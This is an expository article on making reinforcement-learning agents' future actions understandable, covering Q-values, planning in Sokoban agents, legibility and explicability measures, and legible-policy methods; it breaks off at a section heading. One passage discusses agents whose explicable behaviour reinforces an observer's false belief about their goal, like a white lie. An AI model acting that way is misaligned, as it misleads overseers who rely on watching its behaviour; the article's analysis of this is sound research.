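# Making reinforcement-learning agents' future decisions understandable to people: intention, sub-goals and predictability

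## Why a trained agent's next choices are hard to see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated road, and after each action it receives a number that scores what happened. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals, without being told which actions are right. Training can produce a very capable agent, but it does not produce an account of what the agent will do next or what it is trying to achieve. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply such accounts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what each method explains: an agent's behaviour as a whole, one stretch of it, or a single choice. Choices the agent has yet to make are harder to explain than any of these because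 of how such agents work.

### States, rewards and Q-values

At every time step the agent finds itself in a state $s$, meaning the situation at that moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. It takes an action $a$. The environment moves to a new state and hands back a reward $r$. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy, written $\pi$. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

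$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with a column of five squares. The top and bottom squares end the episode. Entering the bottom one gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The agent moves up or down among the three squares in between. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going down has a Q-value of 1 from the lowest of the three, 0.9 from the middle one, and 0.81 from the highest. With $\gamma = 0$, only the move into the bottom square has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, the Q-values in the middle square don't favor either direction, because an agent that goes up can come back and collect the same reward later.

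The agent has to find these numbers without knowing the rules. A standard method, Q-learning, starts from a table of zeros and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the new state and $\eta$ sets how large each correction is. The bracket is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the previous value in the table. In Murphy's example, with $\eta = 1$, the agent wanders until it reaches the bottom by chance, and after that first episode the table holds a 1 for the final step. The second episode adds 0.9 one square higher and the third adds 0.81 above that, so value spreads backwards from the reward. The trained policy picks the action with the largest Q-value.

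The finished table leaves out the events behind each value, which an observer would want to know. Going down from the highest of the three squares is worth 0.81, and so is going *up* from the lowest, since that detour also reaches the reward on the third step. The two routes differ, but their Q-values are the same because a Q-value only adds up future rewards.

Tables work only for tiny problems. For larger ones, a neural network takes in the state and outputs the Q-values, and the same kind of correction adjusts the network's weights. Other methods train a network to output action probabilities directly, instead of choosing the action with the highest Q-value. Among these, actor-critic methods also train a value estimate to make learning more stable. In both approaches the policy is stored in a large set of weights, which nobody can read like an entry in Murphy's table.

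### Sokoban

Much of the research on forecasting what agents will do uses Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8×8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent pushes a box one square by walking into it, as long as no wall or other box is in the way, and it cannot pull boxes. It receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for getting all four into place, with a penalty of 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. An unsolved episode stops after roughly 115 to 120 steps.

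The ban on pulling makes the game hard. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so if the corner is not a target the level is lost, although the agent may keep walking for another hundred steps. Whether a move is sensible therefore depends on what it leaves possible much later. (In general the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP.) Many levels also have more than one solution, so someone who knows the rules and the goal may still not know which box the agent will push to which target. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied plays well, solving 97.3% of levels it had never seen.

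### Why the policy does not give the future

Suppose an observer has the complete policy. It tells them what the agent does in the present state. To learn what the agent will do five steps from now, they need the state five steps from now, and that depends partly on the environment. The probability of a whole run $\tau$, leaving out the rewards, makes this plain:

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_S(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

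The policy supplies the factors $\pi$. The factors $p_S$, which give the probability of each next state, come from the environment, and usually nobody knows them exactly.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) takes this as its starting point and defines two forecasting tasks. The first is to predict the agent's next $L$ actions. The second is to estimate the probability that an event, such as a self-driving car running a red light, happens at least once within $L$ steps. An obvious way to get around the missing factors is to learn them by training a world model, a simulator that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then run the policy inside it. Errors in the simulator then limit how accurate the forecast can be.

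An agent's next moves are easier to predict in Sokoban than on a road because nothing in the game happens by chance. A computer with the exact rules and policy could play out the level and print every move in advance. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect model would make prediction unnecessary, but set this case aside as unrealistic for most settings. Even where such a model is realistic, a person would see only a list of moves such as "up" and "left", with no explanation of their purpose.

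### Agents that plan, and agents that may not

If the policy alone is not enough to show what an agent will do next, the agent's computation may contain a forecast that someone could read. Whether it does depends on the kind of agent, and Chung and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

Explicit planning agents use a simulator before they act. MuZero, a system for board games and video games, tries out sequences of moves in a learned world model. Its search method, Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible continuations, spends most of its tries on the promising branches, and picks the move it has visited most. Thinker, a later design, also has a learned world model, but it learns when and how to query the model instead of following a fixed search procedure. In both, the imagined sequences exist as separate records that a researcher can copy out. However, the agent may not follow them.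 MuZero, for example, searches again at every step and may choose a different continuation.

Implicit planning agents have no world model and no search procedure, yet behave as if they looked ahead. The usual example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that carries a memory from step to step and runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that its solve rate in Sokoban improves by 4.7% when it receives the first board ten times before moving. This suggests that the agent plans, but learned reactions might conceivably produce the same effect. Bush and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, under which an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They examined the internals of a DRC agent and found evidence of all three.

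Non-planning agents have neither a world model nor a search procedure and show no sign of looking ahead. Chung and colleagues give IMPALA, an actor-critic method, as an example and note that such agents tend to do badly at puzzles that require planning. The agents' internal numbers may encode only a compact description of the current board. However, Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs that a plain network of 24 stacked blocks with no memory, trained with IMPALA, also built up plans from layer to layer, so it is safest to read "non-planning" as meaning that nobody has yet found evidence of planning in the agent.

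### Embeddings

If a DRC agent has a plan, the plan is an embedding inside its network, a vector of numbers whose components a person cannot interpret directly. Networks often produce embeddings. For example, an agent that sees through a camera commonly has an encoder that compresses each image into a short vector, and the rest of the network works from that vector.

The agent that Bush and colleagues examined has a memory with three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the 8×8 board. The network updates all 6,144 numbers three times per move. Researchers can tell which square a number belongs to, but nothing labels the seventeenth of the 32, for example, as "a box will leave this square to the left". Training rewards good moves, so the network can use any internal code that leads to them, and it may spread a single idea across many components. Researchers can train a small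 classifier, called a probe, to detect a chosen concept in the numbers, but they have to think of the concept first.

Even when an agent plans explicitly, people may not be able to understand its plans. MuZero's world model turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state, then predicts future hidden states from it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that the hidden state need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to reconstruct the original image. The search can therefore run through vectors that mean nothing to a person. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained an additional network, a decoder, to help interpret these hidden states in Go, Gomoku and three Atari games.

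Chung and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their MuZero agent a different world model, which predicts the board itself. Their remark that people can typically interpret an explicit planner's plan applies to planners built this way, but not to the original MuZero.

### What people ask, and who asks it

The question "What is the agent going to do?" can mean at least three things, which Gyevnar and Towers (2025) separate in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent controls a soldier in a small grid world where skeletons threaten a farming villager. The question may be about the agent's next action (the soldier steps north), its overall goal (protecting the villager rather than killing as many skeletons as possible), or its sub-goal, the intermediate condition it is pursuing on the way (crossing the nearest bridge).

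Knowing an agent's next move often doesn't help people work out its goal, or the reverse. An agent that steps north could be protecting the villager or hunting skeletons. In Sokoban, everybody knows the goal, but that gives them little help in predicting the next move. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly tested whether people can predict the next action, even though training optimises the total reward over an episode. A next action is easy to check, but Gyevnar and Towers argue that an agent may take thousands of actions to reach a goal, too many for anyone to review one at a time.

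Sub-goals usefully describe what lies between an agent's next action and its final goal, but they are the hardest to score. Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's "true" sub-goal, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of the term. They may have to go through the states by hand and write down whatever sub-goal seems to fit the behaviour, without knowing whether the agent was pursuing it.

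People who want to know what an agent will do next have different amounts of time to find out. A developer checking before release that the agent behaves as expected, or working out what went wrong after a failure, can replay an episode as often as they like. Someone working beside the agent needs an answer soon enough to adjust. If the villager's player learns that the soldier is about to cross the bridge, they can move closer to it, and other drivers are safer if they know which way a self-driving car will turn. An overseer needs enough warning to step in before the car reaches the red light. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead an overseer to shut down an agent that would have done nothing wrong.

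### Why a map of important pixels does not answer them

One popular kind of explanation, the saliency map, shows which parts of the input image mattered to the network. A common method is to blur or mask a small patch, run the network again, and record how much its output changes. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map. The map relates the current image to the current output and includes no later states. Because it doesn't show direction, order or outcome, a highlighted box in Sokoban may be one the agent is about to push, walk around, or leave alone until another box is out of the way.

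People infer an agent's goals for themselves and can get them wrong. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and a good tactic is to open a tunnel so that the ball gets in behind the wall. Saliency maps of a trained agent highlight the area around the tunnel, so a viewer may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that conclusion by mirroring the bricks, so that the tunnel appeared on the other side, and then mirroring the ball and paddle as well. The maps did not highlight the new tunnel in a similar way, although they should have if the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

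They also found 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that were based on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues suggest using the maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by altering the game itself.

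## Legibility, predictability and explicability

People can sometimes work out what an agent is doing just by watching it. Researchers who build robots to work beside people have tried to define what makes this easy or hard, and their definitions apply to any agent that acts step by step towards a goal. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the agent's goal from the start of its behaviour. Predictability is how well the observer can foresee the agent's future behaviour. Explicability is how well the behaviour fits an explanation the observer already considers possible.

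An agent's behaviour can be legible, predictable or explicable without being all three, and improving one of these properties can make another worse. For example, a robot can move as expected without making its purpose clear.

### From action to goal, and from goal to action

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes legibility from predictability by the direction of the observer's inference. Legible motion lets an observer infer the goal from the action quickly, confidently and correctly. For example, someone who sees a colleague pouring beans into a grinder infers that the colleague wants coffee. Predictable motion matches the action that an observer would expect if they already knew the goal, as when someone who knows that a colleague wants coffee expects them to go to the grinder.

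They compare this with handwriting. People try to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but in a diary they write hastily, out of habit. A friend who opened the diary would expect the hasty writing, even though careful writing would be easier to read.

Putting numbers on either property requires a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, an idea that psychologists call the principle of rational action. A cost function $C$ defines efficiency, for example as the length of the path. The cheapest path to the goal is then the most predictable, and a whole path $\xi$ gets the score

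$$\text{predictability}(\xi) = \exp(-C(\xi))$$

Each extra unit of cost multiplies the score by about 0.37, so higher-cost paths are less likely but still possible. This seems right, since a path slightly longer than the best one wouldn't greatly surprise anyone.

For legibility, the observer reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, and let $V_G(x)$ be the least cost of getting from $x$ to a goal $G$. Then

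$$P(G \mid S \to Q) \;\propto\; P(G)\,\frac{\exp\big(-(C(S \to Q) + V_G(Q))\big)}{\exp\big(-V_G(S)\big)}$$

$P(G)$ is the observer's belief in the goal beforehand. The numerator contains the cost of the cheapest trip to $G$ that begins with the path already seen, and the denominator contains the cost of the cheapest trip without that restriction. A goal is probable if the observed path is a sensible way to start towards it. (A fuller version adds up the probabilities of all possible paths. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate this by keeping only the cheapest.)

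The legibility score of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way. The average weights early moments more heavily, for instance by the time remaining, because learning the goal only on arrival is of little use to the observer.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent starts at (0,0) and heads for a goal at (1,4), while the observer thinks a second goal at (−1,4) is just as likely. Cost is straight-line distance, so both goals are 4.12 from the start.

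Halfway along the direct path to the right-hand goal, at (0.5,2), the agent has travelled 2.06 and has another 2.06 to go, so its path is no longer than necessary. A trip to the left-hand goal through the same point would be 2.06 + 2.50 = 4.56 long, which is 0.44 more than necessary. The right-hand goal therefore gets a weight of 1 and the left-hand goal a weight of $e^{-0.44} = 0.645$. The observer gives the right-hand goal a probability of 1/1.645, or about 0.61, which is not much better than chance.

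If the agent now bends its path through (1.5,2), the trip to the right-hand goal is 4.56 long, 0.44 longer than necessary. A trip to the left-hand goal through that point would be 5.70 long, 1.58 longer than necessary. The weights are now 0.645 and 0.206, and the probability of the right-hand goal rises to about 0.76. But the extra 0.44 also multiplies the predictability score by 0.645, reducing it by about a third. The agent has made its goal clearer by taking a path that an observer who knew the goal would not have expected.

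The exact probabilities depend on the unit of distance (doubling every distance would turn the 0.61 into 0.71), but the conflict does not.

The formula also has a flaw. The cost so far, $C(S \to Q)$, is the same for both goals, so it cancels out when the observer compares them. The observer's inference therefore depends on where the agent is now, however wasteful its route has been. If the agent wandered out to (10,2) before turning back, its trip would be 19.4 long, nearly five times the direct distance, and the observer in the model would be 88% sure that it was going to the right-hand goal, whereas a real person would probably wonder whether it was broken.

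### How people read direct and exaggerated paths

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the conflict between predictability and legibility on 432 people recruited online. They made videos of a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. They cropped out the human's head so that participants couldn't follow the eyes. Each character made one direct reach and one that bent away from the wrong object. To measure predictability, they told participants the goal, asked them to draw the path they expected, and then had them rate from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked other participants to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

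The direct reach matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on average. The difference was clear for the dot and absent for HERB. Dragan and Srinivasa also report a difference for the human, but their printed p-value of 0.28 is not significant and may be a misprint. The bent reach was more legible, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct reach on a score that rewards early correct answers, where random guessing would have earned 2.5. The experiment therefore showed the same conflict between predictability and legibility as the mathematics, but the conflict was weak, since the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure.

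The result with HERB is the most useful of these for applying the definitions. The researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that reaching straight ahead would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The cost function behind the "predictable" path described none of these expectations. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each person watching.

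In a second study, Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point at which exaggeration stops helping. They generated paths for the dot that were as legible as possible within a cost limit, which they raised in steps up to 320. Legibility, measured on 297 people, rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off, without the significant fall they had expected. However, at high limits people tended either to answer very early or to wait until the end, so the measure missed any confusion in between. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people, showing only the first half of each path. Participants guessed more successfully and confidently at a limit of 40 than on the direct path or at 320. At 320 they were also much more likely to believe that the robot was going to neither object.

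The observer in the formula cannot hold that belief, because the probabilities of the listed goals have to add up to 1.

### Adding "none of these"

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, supply the missing belief. Their observer holds several hypotheses about the agent, each of which may cover its goal, abilities and costs. One further hypothesis, $M_0$, amounts to "I do not know what this agent is". It gives every possible behaviour the same small likelihood, as if the agent acted at random. The observer starts with little belief in $M_0$, but behaviour that is improbable under all the other hypotheses shifts belief towards it. Explicability is the belief that remains on the others after the observer has seen behaviour $\tau$:

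$$E(\tau) = 1 - P(M_0 \mid \tau)$$

Legibility becomes the observer's total belief in the hypotheses that include the agent's true goal. Because this belief is part of $E(\tau)$, legibility can never exceed explicability, so behaviour that the observer cannot explain at all is also illegible. Legibility can be low even when behaviour is fully explicable, because the observer's belief may be split between the right goal and several wrong ones.

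Predictability becomes the probability that the observer assigns to what the agent actually does next, averaged over all the hypotheses. Dragan and Srinivasa's score instead covers the whole path from the start, so an odd beginning lowers it permanently, even though the rest of the path may then be very easy to predict.

In the reworked example, the observer starts with a belief of 0.45 in each goal and 0.1 in $M_0$, which gives every path a weight of 0.2 on the scale where a shortest path has a weight of 1. The starting beliefs and the weight of 0.2 are only illustrative. The table shows the observer's beliefs when the agent reaches each point in the first column.

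| Path goes through | Length of trip | Belief in true goal, without $M_0$ | Belief in true goal, with $M_0$ | Explicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5,2) | 4.12 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| (1.5,2) | 4.56 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| (4,2) | 8.08 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

A gentle bend still makes the goal clearer, but a long detour now makes it less clear. With these settings, the best bend passes near (1.9,2), where the observer's belief in the true goal reaches 0.73. The limit on the detour follows from what the observer believes, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa had to impose one separately by capping the cost of the path.

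Older definitions measured explicability by how close the agent's plan is to one the observer expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines it this way, and treats an agent as more predictable when the observer can see fewer ways for it to complete its plan. The Bayesian version of explicability also takes account of the alternatives to the agent's plan. Suppose an agent takes a mediocre route. If the observer can see only one better route, this is mildly surprising, but if they can see ten, the agent has passed over all of them, and the observer has more reason to doubt that they understand the agent.

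It is not yet clear how well this describes real people. An earlier version of the framework, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020), argued that researchers had studied the measures in isolation, even though the measures compete with one another and people interpret behaviour in more than one way. Sreedharan and colleagues have since described their own user studies as preliminary and called for validation in more general settings. The "neither object" answers that Dragan and Srinivasa collected support the basic idea, since people came to doubt all the listed goals when the path was strange enough, but the answers do not show that doubt grows at the rate Bayes' rule would give.

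### Foreseeable steps, unknown purpose

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate their definitions with an office robot that can move down, left or right and cannot return to a square it has left. You are the floor manager, and you believe it is delivering either coffee or mail. It is in fact delivering coffee. They compare four ways it might set off:

- **P1** is the start of a best route for both errands. You can explain it easily, but you can't tell which errand it is.
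- **P2** is the start of a best route for coffee only, so it is both explicable and legible.
- **P3** is an equally poor start for both errands, but it leads to a corridor that the robot will very probably go down whichever errand it is on. You can foresee its next moves and still have no idea what they are for.
- **P4** is so roundabout that it would make no sense for delivering mail. Without $M_0$ it is extremely legible. With $M_0$, you may well decide that you were wrong about the robot altogether.

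Case P3 matters when someone tests whether people understand a learned agent by asking them to predict its next action. A Sokoban agent pushing a box along a passage one square wide has few options, so people may score well on such a test only because of the level's shape.

Behaviour can also be explicable but unpredictable, or predictable but inexplicable. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example of each in *Explicability?* (2018). In the first, a robot can cross a grid by several equally short routes. All of them are explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take. In the second, a robot with a protruding arm takes a longer route to avoid hitting a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but can predict the rest of the route after the first step because only one way of completing the trip remains.

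This second example depends on when the observer judges the behaviour. Someone who has to keep out of the robot's way needs to know only where it will go from here, whereas someone reviewing the whole trip afterwards will want to know why it went that way. Explicability can also change during a trip, since behaviour that seems strange at first may make sense after a few more steps.

### A goal the observer has not thought of

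Suppose that the agent in the worked example is really going to a charging point at (4,2), which the observer does not know about. It travels straight there, along the same path as the first part of the long detour in the table, so the same numbers apply. When the agent arrives, an observer without $M_0$ is 86% sure that it is on its way to the right-hand goal. An observer with $M_0$ gives "none of these" a probability of 0.66, which is nearer the truth but tells them only that their list is incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that, over longer periods, an agent would have to identify the new hypothesis its observer has formed.

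$M_0$ doesn't help when a wrong hypothesis fits the behaviour. If the true goal were at (1.25,5), the agent would pass through (1,4) on its way. Up to that point, every step would look like part of an efficient trip to the goal the observer had in mind, so explicability would stay high even though the observer was wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be explicable or predictable even when the observer has the wrong goal in mind, for instance when the agent achieves the expected goal while doing something else. High explicability means only that the observer has an explanation, which may be false.

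Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that explicable behaviour can amount to a white lie. An agent that acts to fit people's mistaken picture of it avoids surprising them, but it also sustains the mistake. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (2024) found something similar in a simulation where the observer started with a wrong belief about the agent's goal. When the agent put a very high weight on being predictable, it moved as the observer expected and so strengthened the false belief.

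For someone overseeing an agent, this is more worrying than ordinary confusion, which at least gives them a reason to look more closely.

### Do observers expect efficiency?

All of these numbers depend on the cost function, and so on the assumption that people expect an agent to act efficiently. This seems reasonable for reaching or walking. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that tasks made up of many different actions are harder, because people can have vastly different expectations of how to carry them out.

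Researchers still rely on the premise. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) bases its definition of legibility for an agent's policy on the principle of rational action. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, divide the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. They call the result rationality and treat it as equivalent to predictability. (For the gentle bend in the worked example, it would be 4.12/4.56, or 0.90.) Because this is a ratio, an extra step lowers it less on a long trip than on a short one, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's formula penalises the step equally on both. Persiani and Hellström allow the observer to be mistaken about the agent, and insist that the agent must judge its own legibility using the observer's model of it. In that model, the agent still tries to be efficient.

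Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, compared the premise with what people actually infer. They showed 200 online workers traces of an agent moving on a 6×6 grid and asked which of two goals it was trying to reach. The workers were right 59.4% of the time. The researchers then tried to reproduce the workers' answers with two Bayesian observer models. One assumed that the agent behaved optimally, and it agreed with the workers on 49.8% of traces, no better than chance. The other assumed that the agent moved as real players had in an earlier experiment, and it agreed on 57.6%. Simply assuming that every worker had picked the correct goal would have matched more of their answers than either model did.

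These results are evidence against the efficient-agent premise, but they don't strongly support the alternative. Yu and colleagues describe people's beliefs as highly noisy, and some of the disagreement may be guesswork. Their larger experiment, in which 300 workers watched between four and eight moves on an 8×8 grid, is easier to interpret. When an agent took the shortest path, the workers identified its goal only about 55% to 60% of the time, again with two goals to choose from. Efficient behaviour evidently reveals little about an agent's goal, just as the direct path in the worked example left the observer at 0.61.

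Even if the observer expects efficiency, a learned policy may not be efficient by the observer's standard. Training rewards a high return, which doesn't always require a short path. In Murphy's column of squares with no discounting, an agent could walk away from the reward and come back later without reducing its return. In the Sokoban game that Bush and colleagues used, fifty unnecessary steps reduced the return by 0.5 before discounting, while solving the level added 10. An agent that takes these extra steps scores almost as well as a perfect one, but an observer looking for the shortest solution would take them as evidence of another plan or a fault. Incomplete training can also add mistakes that serve no purpose.

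One way to accommodate such an agent is to replace $\exp(-C)$ with $\exp(-\beta C)$ and choose a small $\beta$, so that detours surprise the observer less. However, every path then also carries less information about the goal. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ lowers the observer's belief from 0.61 to 0.55 halfway along the direct path. At $\beta = 0$ the observer treats all behaviour as equally likely and learns nothing about the goal.

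The alternative is to bring the observer's expectations closer to how the agent actually behaves. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people could learn a robot's cost function by watching the robot over time. In their preliminary tests, this helped with the smooth, direct motion used in their studies but had severe limitations, especially when the cost function was less natural.

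## Training agents to act in ways people can read

Designers can change how an agent acts so that people can understand it better by watching, instead of teaching people what to expect from it. For example, the agent might take a route that makes sense for only one goal, or avoid places where its next state is hard to predict. Most of these methods add a term for legibility or predictability to the agent's existing objective, so the agent may give up some of its ordinary reward.

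### Rewarding actions that single out the goal

The legibility formula in the previous section needs a cost for every path, which is hard to define for many of the tasks that reinforcement-learning agents perform. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, use Q-values instead. They call their method PoL-MDP, short for policy legible Markov decision problem, and it has three steps:

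1. List the $N$ goals that the agent might have, write a reward function for each, and compute the Q-values $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$ of the best policy for each goal.
2. Give every action a new reward, which is high if the action is worth more for the true goal $n$ than for the other goals:

$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_n(s,a))}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(\beta\, Q_m(s,a))}$$

3. Find the policy that maximises this new reward in place of the original one.

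The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in Q-values affect the legible reward. Suppose an agent on an open grid starts at (0,0) and wants to reach B at (2,2), while the observer thinks it may be going to A at (0,2). Reaching a goal is worth 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 5. The trip to B is equally long whether the agent first goes up or right, so both actions have a Q-value of 0.729 for B. Going up also brings the agent closer to A, so it has a Q-value of 0.9 for A and earns a legible reward of only 0.30. Going right has a Q-value of 0.729 for both goals and earns 0.5. On the next step, going right again earns 0.68 and turning up earns 0.5. The legible agent therefore goes all the way along the bottom before turning up, which is still one of the shortest routes to B.

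The agent can be legible here without taking a longer route because there are several shortest routes to choose from. When there is only one, the agent has to weigh legibility against the extra length of a detour. The sum in the formula runs over goals rather than actions, so every action close to A earns little reward, and the agent tends to keep away from A altogether.

PoL-MDP uses only the present state and action. An earlier method by Miura and colleagues, the L-MDP, models what the observer would believe after everything the agent has done so far, which is more realistic but much slower. Faria and colleagues compared the two in mazes with up to 5,625 squares, allowing two hours for each problem. The L-MDP ran out of time on 40% to 60% of problems in most of the tests, while PoL-MDP never ran out of time. Their legibility scores did not differ significantly as the number of goals grew.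 PoL-MDP gains its speed by assuming an observer with no memory, but a person who saw the agent hesitate at a junction will still remember it three steps later.

People found the resulting behaviour easier to read. Faria and colleagues recruited 150 people online and showed each of them ten videos of a robot moving through a maze towards one of six coloured areas. One group saw legible policies and the other saw ordinary optimal ones. People stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal. They were right 85% of the time with the legible policy and 70% with the optimal one, and rated their confidence slightly higher (6.08 against 5.78 out of 7). The average recorded time was also shorter (15.67 seconds against 18.22), but part of this difference comes from accuracy, because the researchers counted every wrong answer as taking the full length of the video.

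A program that infers goals from examples benefited less consistently from the legible policy. When the examples were unrelated moves from random squares, the program needed five legible examples to reach about 80% accuracy, or seven optimal ones. When they were consecutive steps of one trip, which is what a person watching an agent would see, the legible policy had no significant advantage.

### Adjusting a policy after training

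Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, leave the trained agent as it is and correct its choices when it acts. They assume that the agent has several trained policies and is currently following one of them, $\pi_R$. The observer has to work out which. Each action's Q-value gets a penalty if other policies would be likely to take the same action:

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q_R(s,a) + \alpha \log P(\pi_R \mid s,a)$$

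$P(\pi_R \mid s,a)$ is the probability an observer would assign to the right policy after seeing only this action. If no other policy would take the action, the probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. If four policies are equally likely to take it, the probability is 1/4 and the penalty is $1.39\alpha$.

For example, suppose this ambiguous action has a Q-value of 2.0, and another action has a Q-value of 1.5 but would lead the observer to the right policy with probability 0.9. With $\alpha = 1$, the adjusted values are 0.61 and 1.39, so the agent switches to the clearer action. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they are 1.86 and 1.49, so it keeps the ambiguous one. Because the penalty covers only the action the agent is about to take, this method cannot anticipate whether an ambiguous step will lead to clearer ones later, whereas PoL-MDP can accept such a step for that reason.

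It does work for agents that have no destination. Persiani and Hellström trained a neural network to travel through tunnels, with a reward of 1 for each square of its target colour and a penalty of 10 for hitting an obstacle. They then tested it in tunnels with four colours, where the observer had to tell which colour it was trying to collect. The table shows averages over 200 runs for different values of $\alpha$.

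| | $\alpha=0$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's belief in the right policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Share of the possible reward collected | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Runs without hitting an obstacle | 99% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 87% |

The agent kept away from other colours and lost little reward by doing so. Persiani and Hellström conclude that the losses are noticeable only at high values of $\alpha$, but even at the lowest value they tried, the share of runs that ended in a crash rose from 1% to 5%. For a real vehicle, the extra crashes would matter more than the lost reward.

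The observer's belief looks low, given that guessing would yield 0.25, partly because the score is calculated for each action separately. Someone who combined the evidence from many steps would be surer. However, the observer in this experiment was a copy of the agent's own network, and no people took part.

### How far to exaggerate

An agent that maximises legibility alone may never stop exaggerating its movements. Dragan and Srinivasa prove this in *Generating Legible Motion* for a robot reaching for one of two objects. Their program improves the robot's path in small steps, and each step moves every point of the path further from the wrong object, however far away it already is. Each step also makes the modelled observer slightly surer which object the robot is reaching for, even where a real observer would be confused.

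Their solution is to restrict the program to paths whose cost stays below a fixed limit. They call these paths a trust region because they don't trust their model of the observer outside it. When an improvement would take the path over the limit, the program keeps only the part of the change that doesn't raise the cost. The limit has to come from tests on people. In the experiment described in the previous section, a limit of 20 already made paths significantly more legible than the direct one, and raising it beyond 40 brought no further gain.

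The same problem appears in symbolic planning, where plans repeat actions needlessly. Persiani and Hellström presented a method for standard planning software at a workshop in 2021 and posted it online in 2026. A planner receives a list of possible actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and produces up to 200 different plans for the true goal. The method scores how clearly each plan's first action, first two actions, and so on point to that goal, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the highest-scoring plan. Without the penalty, the chosen plans for stacking blocks were on average 6.2 times as long as the shortest ones, because repeating some actions kept raising the score. In a parcel-delivery task, the chosen plans were 3.2 times as long as the shortest ones and scored 3.1 times as high for legibility. A small penalty cut the length to 1.17 times that of the shortest plans,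 but it also cut the legibility score to 1.43 times theirs.

Some tasks leave little room for improvement. In a grid-navigation task, plans without the penalty were 35% longer but only 3% more legible. In a computer-intrusion task, the method produced no improvement, at least when the observer could see every action.

### When the observer sees only part of the behaviour

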